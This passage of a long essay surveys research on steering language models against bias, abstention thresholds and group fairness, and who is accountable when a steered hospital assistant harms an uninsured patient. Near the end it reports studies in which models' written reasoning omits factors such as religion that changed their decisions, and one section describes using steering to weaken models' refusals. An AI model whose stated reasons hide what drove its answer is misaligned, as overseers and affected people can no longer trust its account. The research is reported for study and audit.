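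In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model the same task under two instructions, one saying that it is very accepting and the other that it is very prejudiced, and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. For each of nine kinds of bias, such as age, race and religion, they tried 50 sets of prompts and kept the direction that gave the highest accuracy on BBQ. They then averaged the nine directions into a "steering vector ensemble", which should partly cancel out the quirks of individual sets.

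Both methods improved every model that their developers tried. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BBQ.

| Method | Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSteer | Llama2-7B | 32.2 | 46.3 |
| FairSteer | Llama2-13B | 48.6 | 74.0 |
| FairSteer | Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| FairSteer | Vicuna-7B | 41.3 | 65.4 |
| FairSteer | Vicuna-13B | 63.7 | 77.7 |
| FairSteer | Mistral-7B | 62.2 | 73.4 |
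| Ensemble | Mistral 7B | 53.6 | 69.3 |
| Ensemble | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 81.6 |
| Ensemble | Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.7 | 86.9 |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them had the least room to improve. The ensemble also affected scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which fell from 50.3 to 46.6 for Mistral and rose from 52.9 to 58.1 for Llama.

A bigger concern is that the developers tuned their methods on BBQ, the same test they used to report their results. Li, Fan and colleagues used all 58,492 BBQ questions to train and validate the classifier that decides when to steer, and Siddique and colleagues selected their directions by BBQ accuracy. FairSteer had very little effect on a different test, CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a less stereotyped version. A score of 50% would mean no preference. The six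 models started between 67.8% and 71.5%, and steering lowered these scores by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

### When the model says "unknown" more often

CrowS-Pairs has no "Not enough information" option, which may be why the gain nearly disappears there. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which David Li and Timothy Schneider are in a car that police stop for running a red light. Llama first answered that David Li was driving, and after steering it chose "Can't answer", which is correct. But a model that always chose that option would get every ambiguous question right without being any less prejudiced, and it would be wrong whenever the text does say who was driving.

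Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show how this enters the published bias score. For ambiguous questions, BBQ's score is a product:

bias score = share of questions on which the model names someone × lean

lean = 2 × (share of those answers that fit the stereotype) − 1

The lean is 0 if the model names the stereotyped person half the time and 1 if it always does. A model that never names anyone scores 0, whatever its lean.

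Li, Song and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on 28,824 questions in 11 categories. On questions about religion, steering made the model more likely to choose the stereotype when it named someone. The bias score fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of questions on which the model named someone fell much more, from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing each score by that share gives the lean among answered questions, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148.

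The same division gives a smaller lean after steering in ten of the eleven categories, with religion the exception. The drop in answering made up more than half of the change in only 17% of the 99 combinations of model and settings, so fewer answers do not fully explain the gains on ambiguous questions.

The results were worse on questions where the text gives the answer. The score moved closer to zero in four categories and further from zero in six, although it was small to begin with. In a check of six categories, steering also changed the answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of the questions that had a definite answer, almost as often as on ambiguous ones (23.1%). Steering had mostly made the model abstain more often, and had hardly improved its ability to recognise when information was missing. In a hospital, "cannot be determined" is a wrong answer if the patient's file contains the answer.

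On Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering didn't change the score on ambiguous questions but lowered the score on answerable ones in all six categories tested, which points to a real change in preference. A buyer therefore can't tell from a method's description which effect it will have on a particular model. Li, Song and colleagues also propose a better way to compute the steering direction, based on how strongly each activation influences the competing answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, a direction computed this way changed the rate of answering a fourteenth as much as the usual direction did, and changed the preference four times as much. In a separate comparison on questions about age, a one-line instruction in the prompt reduced the preference for stereotypes more than any of the steering directions did.

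*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only learned to continue text. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the overall bias score did not show this difference. The second result matters more to hospitals and law firms because they nearly always use fine-tuned models. The hypothesized explanation is that fine-tuning entangles behaviours that were more separate before.

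### Side effects on other behaviour

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) gives a more general reason for such spillover, which is that different behaviours share directions in the activations, so a push meant for one also moves others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, and steered three open models towards each one that responded to steering. They generated replies at five strengths for each steered behaviour, had another model score every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4, and calculated how each score changed as the push grew stronger.

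Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while pushes in random directions changed scores by less than 0.01. Some effects ran in only one direction. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A hospital that steered a medical assistant to admit its doubts could therefore make it less thorough.

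Developers often compare two steering directions and assume that dissimilar ones won't interfere. In a study by Ong and colleagues, the best such comparison explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Their own method does better by tracing how a steering change would pass through the model's later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. For the side effects it flagged as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases. This is reliable enough to help decide what to test, but not to replace testing. The method also predicts only average behaviour. If steering made a model less thorough on average, the scores would not show whether it had become much less thorough for one group of patients.

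Steering for one purpose can also change bias directly. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that successful steering against hallucinations usually had small side effects, but one form of it caused large swings in implicit bias in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Implicit bias appears only when a question approaches the subject indirectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, steering that reduced implicit bias could increase explicit bias. A developer who steers a legal assistant towards truthfulness therefore has reason to repeat the bias tests afterwards. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that models steered to follow the supplied text passed the usual tests but were more easily misled by irrelevant material in it.

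### Fair activations and unfair answers

A controller that reduces the difference between groups in a model's activations can increase the difference in the model's answers. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six families of open models a list of books, films or games that a user had liked, and asked for ten recommendations. They repeated the request with only the user's gender, age or race changed, and measured how much the activations and recommendations changed. The correlation between the two measures was weak, rarely exceeding 0.22. Steering made the activations for the two versions up to eight times more similar, but the recommendations differed more than before in every condition tested.

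That controller had succeeded by its own measure. The same thing can happen with a choice between "discharge" and "test", since a close decision can flip even when the activations barely differ. Recommending films is very different from triage, so the effect may differ in size. But auditors of a medical or legal product shouldn't accept similar activations as proof that it treats groups similarly.

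#### Bias behind refusals

Many bias tests also count a refusal to answer as a good result, which can hide a model's biases. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to match social groups with descriptions such as "likely to reoffend", a task that models normally decline. When the researchers used steering to weaken the refusals, every family of models showed preferences for or against particular groups. The steering probably didn't create these preferences, since it left one model's scores on the BBQ bias benchmark mostly unchanged.

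A reader could fairly object that refusing is the right response to such a question, and that a forced guess about a group doesn't show how a model would treat a person whose file it has. The result matters most for products that can't refuse, such as a tool that has to rank all waiting patients by urgency. If a model has a low bias score because it declined to answer, the score provides very little evidence about how fair it would be in such a product.

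#### Training that makes a model less aware of race

Alignment training, which teaches a model to give helpful and inoffensive answers, can reduce one kind of bias and increase another. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. When the model was asked directly whether "black" goes with words for weapons, guilt or bad traits, the share of biased responses fell from 49.6% before training to 8.1% after. When the model had to pair the words itself, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. On this second task, 50% would have meant no bias.

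The trained model seems to have read "black" as a colour in the second task, so it didn't apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the share of biased pairings was only 38.5%. Some of the 91.4% may reflect old associations with the colour rather than prejudice against people. But race also had an effect. When Sun, Mao and colleagues replaced a smaller model's activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a text plainly about race, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

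So this model became less biased when steering made it more aware of race. A developer who tries to remove race from the activations would be doing the opposite. The same issue arises in much simpler systems. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested tabular models, which predict from columns of data instead of text. The models used answers to a US health survey to estimate who had already had a heart attack. With a single cut-off for everyone, one model missed a larger share of women's heart attacks than men's, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Removing the terms that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other answers still carried information about sex. Using separate cut-offs for men and women reduced it to 1.3 points.

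The separate cut-offs equalised the share of heart attacks detected, but they widened the gap in how often a positive result was correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable.

### Steering on medical questions

The studies above that steered a language model against bias used general questions about stereotypes, word pairings and recommendations rather than medical or legal tasks. Studies that steered models on medical questions had other aims.

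*Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (Ray, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) computes steering directions from correct and incorrect answers to medical questions, with separate directions for triage, medical literature and advice to patients. On 216 true-or-false questions, steering improved all nine models. For Gemma-3-27B, accuracy rose from 79% to 84%, and the error rate on safety-critical questions fell from 18% to 11%. These gains are worthwhile, but the study does not compare groups of patients, so the improvement could be equal for everyone or confined to the conditions of one group.

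The word "bias" in this literature can also mislead. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) steered the medical model MedGemma-27B to make it less biased, by which they mean that it should stop inventing medical reasons to support a user's wrong hint. They found that making the model resist hints also made it lose some medical knowledge. A hospital has good reason to want a model that doesn't give in to a mistaken doctor, but this kind of debiasing has no evident connection with race, sex or insurance.

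The objection that a controller can target fairness is therefore partly right. Steering can reduce measured stereotypes, and in some models the change in preference looks real. But these studies have not shown that steering makes medical or legal answers more equal between groups, so a developer who tries it has to test those answers directly.

### How abstention works

Abstention can also change differences between groups. It takes four steps.

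1. The model answers, and the software records a confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be the probability that the model gives to its chosen option.
2. The software compares the score with a threshold. At or above the threshold it shows the answer. Below it, the system declines, and a person has to take over.
3. On test cases with known answers, the developer counts the errors among the cases that the system answered. A higher threshold usually lowers this error rate but leaves more cases unanswered.
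4. The developer chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit, say 10%, with a margin for luck.

The margin reduces the risk that a bad system passes the test by luck. A system with a true error rate of 10% has a 5.2% chance (0.9²⁸) of getting 28 cases in a row right, and a 4.7% chance of getting 29. So a developer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% needs at least 29 answered test cases, even if all the answers are correct. Conformal risk control, a family of methods for setting such thresholds, uses this reasoning to guarantee with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of the answers will be wrong, as long as future cases resemble the test cases.

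The approach works only if the system withholds its worst answers, which it may not do. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 language models on questions about the text of radiology reports. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt made the models decline 272 more questions that could be answered from the reports. Their earlier answers to these questions had averaged 0.701 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.745 for the questions they still answered, a difference that chance could explain. About three quarters of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5. The models declined because of the prompt rather than a threshold, but a hospital could easily make the same mistake by instructing a model to "say if you are unsure".

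### What an average guarantee permits

Suppose a system answers one question from each of 1,000 patients. It gets 8% of the answers wrong for the 900 patients in a large group and 28% wrong for the 100 patients in a small group. That makes 72 + 28 = 100 wrong answers, so the system meets an overall error limit of 10%, even though a patient in the small group is three and a half times as likely to get a wrong answer.

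Whether the system stays within its limit also depends on the mix of patients. If the hospital opens a clinic in another district and the small group grows to 200 of every 1,000 patients, the system gives 64 + 56 = 120 wrong answers, or 12%, which exceeds the limit even though the model has not changed.

Abstention can widen gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using image and text classifiers that predate today's language models. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five datasets. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task about hair colour in photographs, abstention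 lowered the worst-off group's accuracy.

One of their tasks, detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, shows why this can happen. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It is then confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

Suppose there are 100 such patients. The classifier is confident about 50, of whom it gets 20 right, and unsure about 50, of whom it gets 40 right. Its accuracy is 60%. If it abstains on the cases it is unsure about, it discards mostly correct answers, and its accuracy falls to 40%. (These numbers are invented. On the real X-rays, the worst-off group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.)

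Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Abstention improved accuracy in every group when they first trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate across groups. This training requires the developer to know each person's group. The finding also means that abstention is a poor way to repair a model that is already less accurate for some groups.

### Guarantees for each group and what they cost

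An alternative is to guarantee the error rate in every group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) does this for three small language models that answered school science questions. Its groups are easy, medium and hard questions, so the results concern difficulty, not race, sex or income.

Salem and colleagues first showed how an average guarantee fails. They set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have produced this result artificially. But when they used another model's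 confidence instead, the average guarantee still failed in 31 to 39% of trials.

Their full method sets thresholds for small groups first. If a case falls short of its own group's threshold, it is checked against the threshold of a wider group, which the researchers set using only the cases left unanswered in the small groups. To make all the guarantees hold at once, the method divides the 5% allowance for bad luck among the groups. With five groups, each gets 1%, and a group then needs at least 44 test cases without an error instead of 29. A group with fewer cases has no guarantee of its own and depends on the wider group's threshold. The smallest minorities among a hospital's patients are likely to be in that position.

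The models answered far fewer questions under this method:

| Model | Questions answered, average guarantee | Questions answered, guarantee for every group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% |

Part of this loss was avoidable. Qwen3-4B's error rate among answered questions was 1.8%, well below the 10% limit. When the allowance was not divided among the groups, the model answered 58.4% of the questions and still stayed within the limit in all 500 trials. The thresholds also depend on the prompt. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, Qwen3-4B's error rate rose to 20.3%, so a hospital that edits its prompt has to set its thresholds again.

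#### Unequal access to answers

Guaranteeing an error limit for every group makes error rates more equal among the people who get answers, but it can make access to answers much less equal. In the example with 1,000 patients, the large group already meets the 10% limit, so the system can answer all 900. Suppose that in the small group it is most confident about 40 patients and wrong about four of them. To meet the limit, it has to abstain on the other 60. Both groups then meet the limit, but 60% of the small group gets no answer, compared with nobody in the large group.

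The heart-attack study shows this with real data, though again from tabular models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had each model output "yes", "no" or "either", and set it to include the truth for 90% of people on average. This percentage is called coverage, and it differs from the share of people who get a usable answer. Coverage was about 0.99 for people aged 18 to 39 but only 0.82 for those aged 60 and over, who are at the highest risk. The output was "either" for 3.5% of the younger group and 58.6% of the older one, which left those decisions to a clinician. When an older person did get a "yes" or "no", it was wrong 44% of the time.

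Calibrating the model separately by age and sex brought coverage to 0.90 in every group. For people aged 60 and over, this meant answering "either" even more often, in 71.2% of cases. The other 28.8% got a "yes" or "no". The output missed the truth for 10% of the whole group, so about a third of those definite answers must still have been wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as having "90% coverage for every age group", but a buyer would be wrong to take this to mean that nine out of ten definite answers are correct.

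The size of these differences varies by task, so they need to be measured for each one. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease, a guarantee that holds on average fell short in 44% of high-risk subgroups, and calibrating by subgroup fixed this. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) found at least 90% coverage in every subgroup examined without calibrating by subgroup. Neither study used a language model. In education, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that systems predicting pupils' answers in mathematics abstained at nearly the same rate for all genders (19 to 22%), but more often for older pupils, probably because their questions were harder.

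There is reason to expect language models to abstain more often on questions about some groups than others. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a way to train models to decline when they would probably be wrong, and warns that models tend to know less about minority cultures, under-represented groups and less common languages. People who ask about these could repeatedly be told that there is not enough information. The paper states this as a concern and does not measure it, but it follows directly from how abstention works.

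*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested GPT-4 and LLaMA on career advice and found that both answered people of different identities equally often, but that the quality of the interaction differed. A hospital that compares only refusal rates would miss such differences between groups.

Whether being declined by the system harms a patient depends on what happens next. If a senior doctor sees the 60 declined patients within the hour, they may be better off than those who got an automated answer. But if they wait until morning because the department planned its staffing around the system, the guarantee has replaced wrong answers with delays, nearly all of them for patients in the small group.

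## What accountability requires beyond control

If the system declines to answer a patient's question and the patient has to wait until morning for a doctor, they may want to know who decided that this was acceptable. Somebody set the error limit at 10%, and somebody planned the night shift on the assumption that the system would answer most questions. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the patient can't find that out from the system, however reliably it keeps to its limit. A person or an organisation has to explain the decisions.

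### Actor, forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain its conduct to the forum, which can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. A hospital that has to justify its conduct in court after a patient's death is accountable to that court. Publishing a yearly report on its AI tools doesn't make the hospital accountable if nobody has the power to question it.

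According to Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences don't have to be fines. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, yet they often get redress for people who complain.

People often use "accountability" to mean causal responsibility or legal liability, but it differs from both. A person can cause harm without having to answer for it, and a hospital director can have to answer for somebody else's error. Legal liability mostly concerns who has to pay, so an insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that a focus on liability overlooks other valuable aspects of responsibility.

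Transparency helps a forum hold an organization to account, but it can't replace the forum. A hospital could publish every setting of its model and still not have to answer to anyone. Technical control is even further from accountability. Bovens describes control as having power over someone's conduct, including through orders and incentives given in advance, and counts accountability as one form of it. A controller in a language model has power over the model's activations, but it doesn't require anyone to explain anything.

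### What a controller leaves out

A steering method such as Activation-LQR pushes activations towards a target strength along a chosen direction. Someone has to choose that strength and the example prompts that define the direction, and the choice of prompts determines what counts as "toxic" or "unsupported". The controller works the same way whoever made these choices and why, so even examining every number in it wouldn't reveal whether a group of doctors picked the target after a trial or an engineer left it at the default. The controller also gives patients no way to object to the target.

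A hospital should record who chose the controller's settings and why, and give patients somewhere to send complaints. But the records are only useful for accountability if somebody can demand them and act on what they show. The hospital needs an institution that makes this possible, whether or not its model has a controller.

### Four obstacles

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them. All four apply to controlled language models.

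The barrier of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose fault an error was. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it for medicine and a third host it. Steering involves more people, including those who write the example prompts and those who set the steering strength. Bovens answers that a forum can hold the organisation to account without first finding the employee at fault. It can also hold the person at the top responsible, or judge individuals by their own contributions, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors.

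"Bugs" become a barrier to accountability when developers present errors as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developer can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. Better tools weaken this excuse, because an error that once seemed unavoidable may now be a sign of negligence. A hospital that could have measured its model's instability floor but never did can't easily blame a contradictory answer on chance.

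People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. The last barrier to accountability is ownership without liability, where a company sells software but denies responsibility for it in the terms of service.

### A setting that harms one group

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that reads emergency patients' files and advises for or against cardiac tests. It sometimes invents facts, so the vendor includes a steering control with settings from 0 to 10. Higher settings push the model away from statements the file doesn't support. A hospital committee tries the control on old cases, sees that unsupported statements fall from 8% to 2% at setting 6, and chooses that setting.

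At setting 0, the model had sometimes invented a normal result from an earlier test and used it to advise against new ones. Steering mostly stops this. But it also makes the model reluctant to recommend tests unless something in the file supports them, and uninsured patients have shorter files. Among 1,000 patients who need the tests, the assistant now misses these numbers:

| Patients who need tests | Missed at setting 0 | Missed at setting 6 |
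|---|---|---|
| 900 insured | 90 (10%) | 63 (7%) |
| 100 uninsured | 15 (15%) | 35 (35%) |
| All 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) | 98 (9.8%) |

An uninsured 58-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with two hours of chest tightness. The assistant advises against tests, a busy doctor follows the advice, and she has a heart attack at home. The controller worked as intended, and the hospital's overall figures improved.

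| Party | What it knew | What it could change | What it has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Higher settings make the model rely more on the file | The example prompts, the tests and the instructions to hospitals | Why it didn't test the control on short files |
| Hospital | Uninsured patients have short files, and the average had improved | The setting, and which figures it monitors | Why it looked only at the average |
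| Doctor | The woman's symptoms, and that the assistant was usually right | The decision about this patient | Why the symptoms didn't outweigh the advice |

Nobody combined the vendor's knowledge of the control with the hospital's knowledge of its patients. This doesn't excuse them equally. The hospital could have found the problem just by splitting its own figures by insurance status. The vendor couldn't see those figures, but it could have tested short files and warned its customers. The doctor had the least chance of noticing, because a pattern isn't visible in a single patient and the screen didn't show the setting.

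Cooper and colleagues also ask whether an actor owes an explanation only to the person harmed or to everyone exposed to the higher risk. If the 35 patients missed at setting 6 include the 15 whom the assistant would have missed anyway, the setting caused the other 20 misses. The woman may or may not be one of those 20, but the hospital exposed all 100 uninsured patients to the higher risk. If it gives an explanation only to her, the others may never learn of that risk.

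The forums that could hear her case will ask different questions, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A disciplinary tribunal would examine whether the doctor met professional standards, and a civil court whether someone owes damages. Either could finish without asking why the committee chose setting 6. Statutes assign some duties to vendors and hospitals in advance, but someone still has to ask about the committee's choice.

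### Is anyone responsible?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody may be responsible in cases like this. It starts from the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, so an operator who uses it accordingly has control and accepts responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer remains responsible for defects. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

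Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour comes from data and experience, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or check it. Neither therefore has enough control to be justly held responsible. Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias argues that the programmer can't justly be blamed for a false alarm if people knew the program's limits beforehand. Matthias may be right about blame, but somebody decided that false alarms were less serious than missed cancers and can explain why, even though nobody could predict which healthy patient would get a false alarm. The committee that chose setting 6 can likewise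 explain its choice.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. If the hospital's model has fixed parameters, the hospital can measure its error rates before using it and expect similar rates later, as long as its patients stay similar. Matthias anticipates this reply and answers that statistics cannot rule out individual errors. But the complaint in the hospital is that the assistant missed 35% of uninsured patients in need instead of 15%, and a test could have shown that rate without predicting what would happen to any one patient.

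Someone may have to explain a decision even when nobody deserves blame for it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes being a fitting target for blame from being in a position to explain or justify an action. Matthias's argument is a much bigger problem for blame than for explanation. A forum can require the committee to explain its choice before anyone knows whether the committee is to blame.

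### Control by people who understand the system

Philosophers have also tried to prevent such gaps through design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful" control. A person who presses a button whenever a light goes on is part of the process but controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

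Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. This can fail, as it did with a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. The hospital's assistant fails in a similar way. The hospital wanted fewer invented facts to make care safer, but for uninsured patients the model responds to how much previous doctors wrote.

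Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system, who understands or could understand what it can do, and who recognises that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. That person needn't be present when the harm occurs. Drunk drivers may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but they are responsible because they decided earlier to drink. In the hospital, responsibility traces back to the meeting where the committee chose the setting, since the committee could have found out what the setting would do. Users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. A vendor that sells a steering control with no way to compare its effects on different patients fails in that duty.

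Meeting these conditions takes much more than a controller that keeps activations near a target. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet them while pursuing bad goals. Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons may not favour a single option. One committee might tolerate more invented facts to avoid missing patients with short files, another might not, and both could be rational. Tracking can't settle such a choice, so the committee has to make it and be able to defend it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review, found no consistent set of essential conditions for meaningful control in the literature, although tracking and tracing were among the common ones.

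### Blame for the nearest person

The doctor is the easiest person to blame for the woman's discharge. Her file names the doctor, but probably not the committee members or the engineers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and warns that people may hold someone responsible who had little control over what the system did. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

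A rule that "the doctor makes the final decision" is a safeguard if the doctor has the time, information and authority to disagree with the model. If the hospital plans for four minutes per patient and hides the model's setting from the doctor, the rule mainly determines who takes the blame. Disciplining the doctor doesn't change the setting, so it stays in place for the next uninsured patient.

The doctor is still partly responsible. Chest tightness is a warning sign that a doctor should recognise without an assistant's help, and a doctor who never questions the assistant's advice isn't really supervising it. The doctor should answer for the decision about this patient, and the hospital for the conditions under which the doctor made it.

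### Whether finer control brings more responsibility

If responsibility depends on control, a hospital that can adjust its model should bear more responsibility than one that can't. Before the vendor added the steering control, the hospital could only choose whether to use the assistant. Now it can also choose how strongly to steer, and it has to justify that choice even if it leaves the control at the default.

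A committee that sees only a scale from "less faithful" to "more faithful" can change the model but doesn't know enough to do so responsibly. Its first duty is to find out what the setting does, or to keep the model out of use until somebody has. Research on side effects makes ignorance harder to excuse. Given the findings of Ong and colleagues, a hospital should expect its setting to affect more than unsupported statements.

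Vendors could exploit this by adding controls and then claiming that any harm is the customer's fault. That claim assumes that the vendor becomes less responsible as the hospital becomes more so. But in this case, the vendor's failure to test short files is just as serious even though the hospital also failed to split its figures, since either precaution could have protected the woman.

If finer control brings more responsibility, a hospital might also have an incentive to choose a model it can't adjust, or to avoid measuring differences between groups so that it can't be said to have known about them. The tracing condition largely removes this advantage, because a hospital that chooses not to measure these differences is responsible for that choice, much as the driver is responsible for drinking.

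### Reconstructing what happened

Stability makes it much easier to account for a particular decision. If the hospital has logged the exact input, the model version, the steering direction and strength, and the sampling settings, an investigator can run the woman's case again at setting 6 and at setting 0. Suppose decoding is fixed and the run at setting 6 reproduces the original answer. If the model then recommends tests at setting 0, the investigator can conclude that the setting changed the answer in her case, which couldn't be established from the group figures.

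Random sampling makes the answer less certain. The assistant might recommend tests in 30 of 100 runs at setting 6 and in 85 of 100 at setting 0. Steering would then have lowered her chance of getting the tests by about 55 percentage points, but she might not have got them at setting 0 either. A logged seed can remove some of this doubt if the hospital runs the model itself, but the vendor of a hosted model may have replaced the version the hospital used. A hospital that wants to be able to investigate therefore has to secure access to old versions when it signs the contract.

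Logs like these are commonly recommended for other high-risk systems. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* quotes an engineers' initiative recommending that automated weapons have audit trails to help guarantee accountability. The hospital's audit trail should also include the committee's minutes. Rerunning the case can show that setting 6 changed the advice, but only the people who chose that setting can explain why they thought it was acceptable.

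### Why the model's own reasons are weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the assistant may have produced a paragraph explaining why the woman didn't need tests. An investigator might hope to save time by reading it. If the paragraph doesn't mention insurance, that seems to show insurance played no part.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this inference is unsafe. The researchers had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. Another model suggested details that might influence the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one with a given detail and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers then checked whether the decisions changed in one direction more often than chance would explain, and whether the models had cited the detail as a reason.

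Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, though the financial details stayed the same. In one reply, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, and in the other it found that good creditworthiness outweighed them. Neither reply cited religion. A single pair could differ by chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

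In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with names common among Black Americans by about three to five points without citing this as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair. None of the three tasks was medical or legal. In many other tests, the models did cite the detail being tested. But the researchers also counted a detail as cited when a model wrote that it was "not a factor", so a citation doesn't necessarily mean the model acknowledged the detail's influence.

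A model can also produce biased reasoning and an unbiased answer, or the reverse. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in five open models on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases, so bias in the reasoning usually accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers. Another language model judged which reasoning was biased, and any errors it made may have weakened the correlation.

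The written reasoning can affect the answer, though. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers. So if the assistant had written that uninsured patients tend to exaggerate, the hospital should be alarmed. If it had written only about her symptoms, the hospital would still need to change the insurance status in her file and rerun the case. Because shorter files are the real problem here, the hospital should also try adding the kind of history an insured patient's file would contain.

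The doctor and the hospital can't use the model's paragraph to account for their own decisions either. It may describe why tests seemed unnecessary, but it can't explain why the doctor accepted the advice or why the committee chose setting 6.

### Can a deployer disown its system's words?

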